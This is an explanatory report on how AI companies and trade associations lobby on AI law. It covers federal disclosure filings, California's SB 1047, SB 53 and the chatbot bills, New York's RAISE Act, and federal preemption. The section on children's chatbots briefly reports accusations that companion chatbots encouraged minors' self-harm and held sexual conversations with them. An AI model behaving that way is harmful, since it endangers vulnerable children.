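- **Line 14, accounting method.** Anthropic used the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions, so whatever it spent on state bills in California or New York is extra.
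- **Line 15, general subjects.** It chose three codes: computer industry, science and technology, and defence. It entered nearly the same list of issues under each, so a researcher who counted every mention would triple the apparent activity.
- **Line 16, specific issues.** Anthropic gave the numbers of three bills: the KIDS Act on online safety, the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls, and a bill to set up a commission on the future economy. It also listed the annual defence bill and the federal budget. Other entries, such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover almost anything. It did not give its position on any of the bills.
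- **Line 17, who was contacted.** Anthropic listed the House, the Senate and the White House Office, without the names of any officials.
- **Line 18, lobbyists.** It named the seven lobbyists and gave the previous government jobs of the three new ones. Amodei was not on the list.
- **Line 19, foreign interests.** It reported none.

Line 17 does not list the Defense Department, although line 16 covers military procurement and Anthropic was in a dispute with the department during the quarter. This does not mean that Anthropic broke the rules, since executives who don't qualify as lobbyists may have handled the talks, or the talks may have counted as contract negotiations. But anyone relying on the filing alone would miss the company's most important contact with the government in that period.

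Anthropic's next filing, its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, is more detailed, listing twelve bills by number and adding the Commerce and Treasury departments to the bodies contacted. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses $890,000 in spending but describes the company's issues in only a few words, such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", and names no bill. Congress was debating preemption during those months, but the report does not show whether OpenAI's four lobbyists raised it.

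Almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending must concern AI in some way, but companies with many businesses also lobby on other subjects. Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter gives a single total of $4,590,000 for lobbying on AI, postal rates, drones, credit cards, immigration, taxes and much else. The share spent on AI could be a tenth or a half. Any figure for large technology companies' spending on AI lobbying is therefore a guess unless it counts only companies that work on little besides AI.

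### Why companies work through associations

The simplest reason for companies to lobby through a trade association is cost. An association can follow bills in dozens of state capitals and split the expense among all its members, which helps small companies most. The trade association TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, less than a tenth of what Meta spent on its own.

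An association can also take an unpopular position so that its members don't have to. A company that advertises its commitment to safety might not want to sign a letter opposing a safety bill. If its association sends the letter, the company can benefit while telling journalists that it is still studying the bill. Outsiders can't distinguish that company from a member that sincerely disagrees with the letter.

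Disagreement among members limits what an association can say. Amazon and Meta both belong to the CCIA, but *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard study of comments to the White House, puts them on opposite sides over open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta argued that export controls on such models would weaken the United States, while the study says that Amazon saw openness as a security risk. The evidence for Amazon's view is thin, since the passage the study quotes is about using AI for cyber defence. If the two do disagree, their association can stay silent or say something vague enough for both to accept. The study found that the US Chamber of Commerce took a middle position, supporting targeted export controls but warning against excessive burdens on American companies.

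A member that can't accept its association's position can say so publicly or leave. Apple did both in October 2009, after the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Apple wrote that it supported such limits and was resigning from the Chamber. Few companies leave, because they would also lose the association's help on taxes, trade and other issues. An AI developer that wants mandatory safety tests faces the same choice if its association lobbies for voluntary ones. If it stays and keeps quiet, part of its dues may pay for lobbying against its own policy.

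### Where the industry disagrees

Carvão and colleagues studied the 10,068 comments that the White House published after it asked for advice on a national AI plan in early 2025. They read 45 closely, from large technology companies, smaller ones, venture capital investors, associations and other groups. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to sort the full set by type of organisation and by outlook, such as "accelerationist" for those who wanted speed and little regulation, or "safety advocate" for those most worried about catastrophic risks. Each comment could have two outlooks.

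The researchers first compared Gemini with an OpenAI model. The two models' labels matched about 99 percent of the time for type of organisation and about 85 percent for outlook, though both could have misclassified a comment in the same way. Of the comments left after 485 were discarded as off-topic, unserious or vague, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. The last group included trade associations, so only the close reading helps to compare them with their members.

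Nearly all the companies and investors wanted the United States to lead in AI and preferred light regulation. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors also asked for federal preemption of state laws. Beyond that, their positions differed:

- **Large technology companies.** OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised speed. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on public trust and supported a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Anthropic was the main exception to the preference for voluntary rules, because it wanted mandatory testing if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks.
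- **Venture capital.** Investors were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called state requirements to assess an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups". Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who use AI to cause harm, and objected to rules based on harms that had not yet happened.
- **Smaller technology companies.** These had no common line. Workday and ServiceNow supported voluntary standards much as Microsoft did, Cloudflare wanted open models to move freely across borders, and CrowdStrike concentrated on cyberattacks.

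The split between large companies and investors makes commercial sense. A company with thousands of lawyers and engineers can absorb the cost of documentation, and may gain if customers trust its products more. A start-up with ten employees might have to spend its investors' money on compliance before it has a product.

The study is weaker on small companies. The five it examined closely, Workday, ServiceNow, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Snowflake, are all publicly traded and have thousands of employees. Start-ups appear mainly through their investors, who have their own interest in quick growth. The companies were also writing to an administration that had just announced it would remove barriers to AI, so those that wanted stricter rules had a reason to understate that preference. Some have since changed their positions, as Altman and Amodei did in calling for a slowdown.

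### The case for lobbying and the case against it

The industry's best argument for lobbying, as for its public statements, is that lawmakers need its technical knowledge. IBM, for instance, asked the White House to separate the duties of a model's developer from those of the businesses that use it. A law that confused the two could require a developer to report on uses it can't see, and the developer's lobbyists would probably notice the mistake before a legislator did.

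Companies can also point out that their opponents lobby. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. A songwriters' group paid more than Apple or Anthropic, though this comparison appears to cover only fees to outside firms. If AI companies did not lobby, Congress would hear mostly from copyright owners on copyright. One critic, Michael Beckel of Issue One, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that companies in every sector want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives".

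Critics object that lawmakers do not hear all sides equally. Alphabet alone paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, because some companies favour more oversight and the record industry wants tighter copyright rules. But most of the public wants stricter AI rules, and no group representing the public has a lobbying budget comparable to Meta's.

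Critics argue that companies are buying favours as well as attention. Issue One points to Zuckerberg's appointment to a White House advisory council on AI, and says the White House stepped in to spare him and Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats lobbying and election spending as parts of one effort, and compares it with the methods of oil, drug and cryptocurrency companies. A lawmaker may listen more carefully to a lobbyist whose client could pay for advertisements against her. These suspicions are reasonable, but it is hard to show that money changed a decision when the president already agreed with the companies.

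Better disclosure would help settle some of these arguments without restricting anyone's right to lobby. Meta publishes links to its federal and state lobbying reports, which it says detail the issues that matter to it, but a list of issues doesn't show which side a company took. Colorado already requires lobbyists to state whether they support or oppose a bill, and Congress could add the same question to the federal form. Companies could still conceal their positions by lobbying through trade associations, unless the associations also had to name the members that asked for each position.

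## Company positions on state AI bills

In letters on state bills, companies usually state their position and reasons, which their federal lobbying reports leave out. The most revealing letters concern California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. A year later, California passed a much milder law based on disclosure, and most of the large developers left it to their trade associations to oppose it.

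### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

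1. protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol before training began;
2. test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one;
3. hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
4. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
5. report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

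The bill also protected whistleblowers and made cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

The third duty resembled the promise that companies had made at Seoul in May 2024, except that a court could have enforced it.

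### How the bill changed

The Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection marked up a substantial rewrite that applied the bill's duties to every covered model. The earlier text had exempted developers from most of those duties if they certified that their models lacked hazardous capabilities.

The largest concessions came in mid-August, after the letters from industry. Nathan Calvin explains each of them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The table compares the June mark-up with the final text.

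| Subject | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning someone else's model | Covered above 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered only if it also cost more than $10 million |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |
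| Safety protocol | Copy to the regulator | Redacted copy to the public |

The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so a developer that acted as a careful company would have could defend itself even if a disaster followed.

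Wiener's changes gave the public a right to read the protocols and moved the audits two years earlier, but they also removed most of the state's power to punish a careless developer before anything went wrong.

### Who took which side

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended". It told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports.

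Meta registered "concerns" about the bill, but its letter was more critical than that word suggests. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote in June that the bill was based on a fundamental misunderstanding of the technology and placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models. He also objected that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests it required (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*).

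OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, after the amendments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, praised the aim of safe development and asked for no changes to the text. He objected to a state regulating frontier models at all and wanted the federal government to do it instead. He argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down.

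Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom for Anthropic on the same day. Anthropic had earlier registered "support if amended", and Amodei judged the new text to be about halfway between the original and the version it had requested. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. News outlets often reported this as support. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) more accurately calls it cautious support, though Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

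Anthropic's requests also weakened the bill. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division and stop the state from enforcing the bill's rules before any harm had occurred, and it largely got both changes. In August it still objected that the bill gave developers too little time to report incidents and protected whistleblowers too broadly. But Amodei defended the parts that would have burdened Anthropic, including liability for foreseeable harm. He also argued that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI.

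Elon Musk endorsed the bill in a lukewarm post on X, although it might have covered the large models his company xAI was training. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting it (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024)). At three of these companies, some staff publicly contradicted their employer.

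The investors were the most hostile. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter that about 140 of them signed. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a long legal critique on August 2, before the main amendments. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, and its allies dismissed the harms as "entirely theoretical" in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote jointly with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two developers of open AI tools, that they supported the bill's goals but feared it would harm open-source software.

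### The objections against the wording

The most alarming claim came from Y Combinator's letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, which warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". That was wrong even under the earlier text, because perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, and failing to foresee misuse is not a false statement. Andreessen Horowitz was more careful, accepting that perjury requires wilfulness but noting that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions about risk and would probably list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, so neither objection applied to the bill that reached Newsom.

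Civil liability was a more serious matter. The final text excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled, as well as harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Within those limits, a developer could still be liable for harm that someone else caused with its model, and it could not pass that liability on to its customers by contract. Companies were right that this would be new for the software industry. Whether it was unfair depends on whether a careful developer could have prevented the harm, which the court would decide under the reasonable-care standard.

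Sherman's complaint about missing benchmarks fits the bill's text less well. The bill let each developer design its own tests and required it to consider industry practice and federal guidance. There was no state benchmark to fail, but a judge could still have to decide, without a settled standard, whether a developer's tests had been good enough.

Opponents had a good point that the duty not to release a model if it, or a derivative of it, posed an unreasonable risk would be harder to meet for open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests and ban users. A company that publishes the weights can do neither, and users can train the safeguards out of their copies. The same model could therefore be lawful to sell as a service and unlawful to give away. Meta, which released its Llama models openly, had more to lose from this than OpenAI did. But the difference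 in treatment followed from a real difference in risk, and a law on catastrophic harm could hardly leave it out. Opponents also objected that a developer would have to shut down copies that other people had already downloaded. This was a bad point, because "full shutdown" in the final text covered only copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The definition of a derivative was also badly drafted. It included copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned cheaply, which is how most people would remove a model's safeguards. A court might have corrected the wording, but the mistake gives some support to those who called the bill vague.

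Andreessen Horowitz argued that early-stage start-ups routinely exceeded the bill's $100 million threshold, and cited companies that had raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's fundraising or its total spending on several models. The firm was right that the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendment added one of $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar minimums could change only with inflation.

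Very few start-ups would therefore have had duties of their own. They could still have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing the free models that many of them build on. That worry was reasonable, but it depended on a prediction about Meta's behaviour, and Meta had an interest in making the threat sound credible.

No change in wording could have fully answered OpenAI's objection to state laws, because California's bill could not stop other states from writing different rules. The bill did give way to any conflicting federal law, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. OpenAI instead supported three federal bills, which it said would back a government safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. None of those purposes requires a developer to test a model or hold one back, so OpenAI was asking California to wait for federal requirements that were not in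 the bills it supported.

OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. In remarks at Y Combinator, Wiener replied to such warnings that opponents had predicted the same exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that it never happened. Moving would help a company only if the law did not apply outside California. Andreessen Horowitz thought that applying it beyond the state would violate the Constitution's limits on state interference with national commerce, but no court ever had to decide the question.

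### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he rejected two of the industry's main arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

His main criticism was that the bill regulated only the largest models, which he wrote could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became equally dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This second complaint is weak because the duties concerned whether a model could help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and a developer would not have had to meet them again for each ordinary use.

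Newsom's first reason closely matches an argument from the California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and TechNet, which later described their position on SB 1047 as concern about the danger from small developers. The match doesn't show that the groups persuaded him. He had warned against overregulation in May, and eight members of Congress from his own party had urged a veto. If he had fully accepted his own argument, he would have asked for a law that covered more companies, but the law he signed a year later covered fewer.

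### Why SB 53 drew less opposition

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The developer must publish a report with each new model and send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

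SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, set a standard that safety frameworks must meet, or make developers liable for what others do with their models. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law alone would therefore not stop a company from withdrawing a safety promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Wiener narrowed the bill further to win over opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes, which:

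- removed independent audits, due to start in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation;
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers;
- ended whistleblower protection for contractors.

For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Removing contractors matters because outside testers are often best placed to notice that a company's published results are misleading.

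SB 53 had a quieter reception mainly because it required large developers to do what many of them already did. Several had published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and most released some account of their tests with each model. A company that opposed the bill would have had to explain why it objected to being held to commitments it had already made.

Anthropic endorsed the bill. In a letter that the committee's analysis quotes at length, the company wrote that the bill would formalise its existing practices and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It warned that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. This is a good public reason to support the bill, and also a commercial one, since Anthropic was already paying for these practices. The endorsement is still stronger evidence than the letter on SB 1047, because Anthropic registered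 as a supporter and asked legislators to pass the bill.

Trade associations still objected to SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed it, while the CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce registered "oppose unless amended". These three groups asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, stronger protection for trade secrets and no special whistleblower rules for AI. Although investors had criticised SB 1047 for covering start-ups, the three groups objected to exempting small developers from SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a smaller firm could build a powerful model.

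Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI do not appear on the committee's list under their own names. Google, Meta and Amazon were members of the CCIA, so an association they funded opposed the bill while they avoided doing so themselves. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement. It was too late to influence a vote, but Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign the bill. He signed it at the end of September 2025.

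### OpenAI's letter to the governor

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53. Some critics count the company as an opponent because of a letter that Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, sent to California Governor Gavin Newsom on August 11, 2025. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), never mentions the bill. In it, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

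OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would have satisfied California's law without doing anything more. Compliance would also have depended on signing an agreement, and California would have had no means of its own to act if the company then broke it.

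The final law contains a stricter version of the idea. A state office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as demanding and is intended to address catastrophic risk. In the letter, Lehane asked for a way around the bill's main duties without registering opposition to the bill. It is fair to describe this as an attempt to weaken the bill.

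### The subpoenas

By October 2025, Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. He wrote on X that month that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had also registered support for the bill, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed him too.

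Kwon replied publicly that the subpoenas came from OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Kwon added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode's work.

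Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money, since a company may reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is funding an apparently independent group. The explanation accounts much less well for the demand for messages with legislators about a pending bill, because the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's structure, not California's safety rules. The public record does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. But whatever the motive, a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and other groups may hesitate to criticise a company that issues subpoenas.

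### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer, wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, but it also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Bores later ran for Congress, a super PAC funded by the AI industry spent heavily against him.

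The opposition combined letters, lobbying and advertising. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto, and the CCIA and Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, also opposed the bill. The American Innovators Network, a coalition that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator lead, ran the campaign aimed at voters. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* traced its spending through state filings and advertising records:

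- The network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York. One firm planned "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters, online petitions and social media campaigns.
- It spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the bill, which Google showed more than six million times.
- It spent between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, some of which gave viewers a form letter to send to Hochul.

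Other advertisements on X warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs in New York. These sums are small compared with a large company's lobbying budget, but they bought a lot of attention for a bill that most New Yorkers had probably never heard of. A governor who receives hundreds of copies of a form letter can't easily tell how many senders would have written on their own.

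Bores said he sent early drafts of the bill to the leading AI companies, and some replied with detailed comments. He said California venture capital firms declined to suggest changes and then paid for the campaign to defeat it. Bores is on one side of the dispute, but his account is consistent with how investors and developers differed over SB 1047.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. New York's governor can negotiate such changes after a bill has passed, and the legislature then enacts them as amendments. The table's information on the passed version comes from Transformer, and its information on the final law comes from Hochul's announcement and a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a financial news outlet.

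| Clause | As passed | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| First violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| Repeat violations | Up to $30 million | Up to $3 million |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
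| Oversight office | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The first change matters because some laboratories spend heavily on training before they sell anything. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The passed version would probably have covered it, but the final law exempts such a company until its revenue reaches $500 million, however powerful its models are.

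Opponents did not get a veto, but they got rid of the provision that most resembled SB 1047. Although the advertising may have helped, California's new law, SB 53, probably mattered more because it gave Hochul a text that large developers had already accepted and an answer to complaints about a patchwork of state laws. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and gained an office to monitor developers, so the final act is somewhat stricter than SB 53.

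The developers' positions also shifted. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, had criticised the bill in 2025. When Hochul signed the rewritten version, both Anthropic and OpenAI told the New York Times that they supported it, while asking for a federal law. The rewritten version lacked the original's strictest clause, so neither company's support for it amounts to support for the original bill.

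### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had dropped such a requirement. Auditors can check whether a company's published account of its safety work is true, which people who only read the account cannot do.

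News reports in 2026 linked OpenAI to a separate Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability. Supporting such a bill would be consistent with OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, which objected to state rules on frontier safety but not to all state laws. However, it would weaken the company's argument that the federal government should handle such questions. Organisations in Illinois can file witness slips to register as proponents or opponents of a particular bill, and these slips are better evidence of a company's position than press reports.

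### Chatbots for children

Two California bills on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, divided people differently. Parents had accused chatbots of encouraging their children to kill themselves, and journalists had reported sexual conversations between chatbots and minors. NetChoice had called the dangers in SB 1047 theoretical, but it was harder to say that about these harms.

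AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to tell users that they were talking to a machine, maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide, and take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from steering minors towards sexual conduct.

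Industry groups at first opposed two California bills on AI companions, SB 243 and AB 1064. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, describes how several of them came to accept SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064 after winning changes to it. Amendments removed third-party audits, exempted products such as video games and smart speakers, and delayed some requirements. The head of the Chamber of Progress then called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable", and the CCIA considered it more reasonable than AB 1064.

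As the industry moved from opposing SB 243 towards supporting it, child-safety groups withdrew their support. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics all did so days before the final vote. The paediatricians feared that such a weak law would mislead parents into thinking their children were protected.

The industry was also divided. The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both SB 243 and AB 1064, arguing that SB 243 would expose small companies to speculative lawsuits. TechNet opposed AB 1064 and still had concerns about SB 243. Large companies can more easily afford a suicide-prevention protocol and the lawyers to defend it, so the industry split along the same commercial lines as it did over SB 1047.

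| Group | California lobbying, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 |
| CCIA | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 |

These totals, which Lima-Strong took from state filings, cover many other bills and end before the busiest months. Over three months, the network also spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital ads about California politics. More than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, mostly by claiming that it would take useful tools away from students and teachers. TechNet spent about $10,000 on a similar message. Neither campaign focused much on companion chatbots, which were much harder to defend than chatbots that help with homework.

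The objection that AB 1064 was too broad had some merit. A general-purpose chatbot can produce almost any text, so a company could rarely show that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of a harmful reply. That standard is far stricter than SB 1047's standard of reasonable care. A cautious company might have responded by barring everyone under 18, including children who used the chatbot only for schoolwork.

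Newsom gave the same reason when he vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, writing that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. He signed SB 243 the same day. Two people familiar with the talks had told Lima-Strong that the governor's office helped shape the late amendments to SB 243, so the industry may have been following his preferences as much as influencing them. Public anger over children's safety made it hard for companies to oppose every bill, but they could oppose AB 1064 without also opposing the milder SB 243.

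### Positions by company

The table covers positions that companies and associations took in their own letters, registrations and public statements. A dash does not mean that a company was neutral.

| Company or group | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AB 1064 and SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Support | Supported the signed version | – |
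| OpenAI | Oppose | Asked for EU or federal agreements to count as compliance | Supported the signed version | – |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | – | – | – |
| Meta | "Concerns" | Favourable comment after passage | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | – | – | – |
| American Innovators Network | – | – | Oppose | Asked for a veto of both |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | Asked for a veto | Opposed AB 1064, praised SB 243 |
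| CCIA | – | Oppose unless amended | Oppose | Opposed AB 1064, preferred SB 243 |
| TechNet | – | Oppose unless amended | – | Opposed AB 1064, had concerns about SB 243 |
| NetChoice | Asked for a veto | – | Asked for a veto | – |

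## Company positions on federal AI law

Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI, so state laws such as California's SB 53 are the only American statutes written specifically for frontier developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all asked for a federal law to override them. Preemption is worth more to a company than defeating any single state bill, because one federal law could end the fights in every state. A company that defeats a state bill may face a new version the next year, as happened when SB 53 followed SB 1047, and it has to repeat the effort in every other state that takes up the subject.

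Preemption also appeals to companies that agree on little else. An investor who wants no AI rules and a developer who would accept annual audits can both ask for "one national standard" and postpone the argument about how strict it should be.

### One national rule or fifty state ones

The best argument for a national rule is that, without one, the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote for its legislators. Developers train a model once and offer it nationwide, and they can't sensibly build a separate version for each state. The dangers that frontier laws address, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, also cross state borders, and federal agencies hold the classified information needed to judge them.

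The best argument for letting states regulate AI is that they have acted and Congress has not. If a federal law overrides theirs and then proves weak or goes out of date, only Congress can fix it. States can also try different approaches. Illinois will require the audits that California dropped, and other states can see whether they work. A federal minimum would give companies a common set of basic duties without ending these experiments.

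The strength of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws depends largely on whether those laws conflict. A company can't obey two laws that require opposite things, but if one is just stricter, it can follow that one everywhere. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's ordinary 15-day deadline. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the leading frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan shared several important features, including a duty to publish safety protocols. The complaint is therefore fairly weak for frontier laws, though it is probably stronger for the hundreds of state bills on other uses of AI.

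### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. The moratorium looked like such a provision. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to solve this by requiring states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal programme for building broadband connections.

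Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the White House for preemption before the House vote. Their requests show that they wanted Congress to override state laws, but not that each company wanted a ten-year ban on such laws with no federal rules in their place.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium in Amodei's New York Times essay of June 5, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. This was a real disagreement with the president's most important bill, over a measure that would have freed Anthropic from state regulation. The transparency law Amodei proposed instead would have required little change from the company, which already published much of the information such a law would cover.

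The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since even Ted Cruz, whose committee had rewritten the measure, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* better explains the defeat by noting that the moratorium would have eliminated nearly all state law aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing", which a growing number of politicians rejected. The institute expected that any later attempt to ban such state laws would also need substantive federal rules.

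### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption first tried again without such rules. In November 2025, Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill despite objections from Republican governors, but that attempt also failed.

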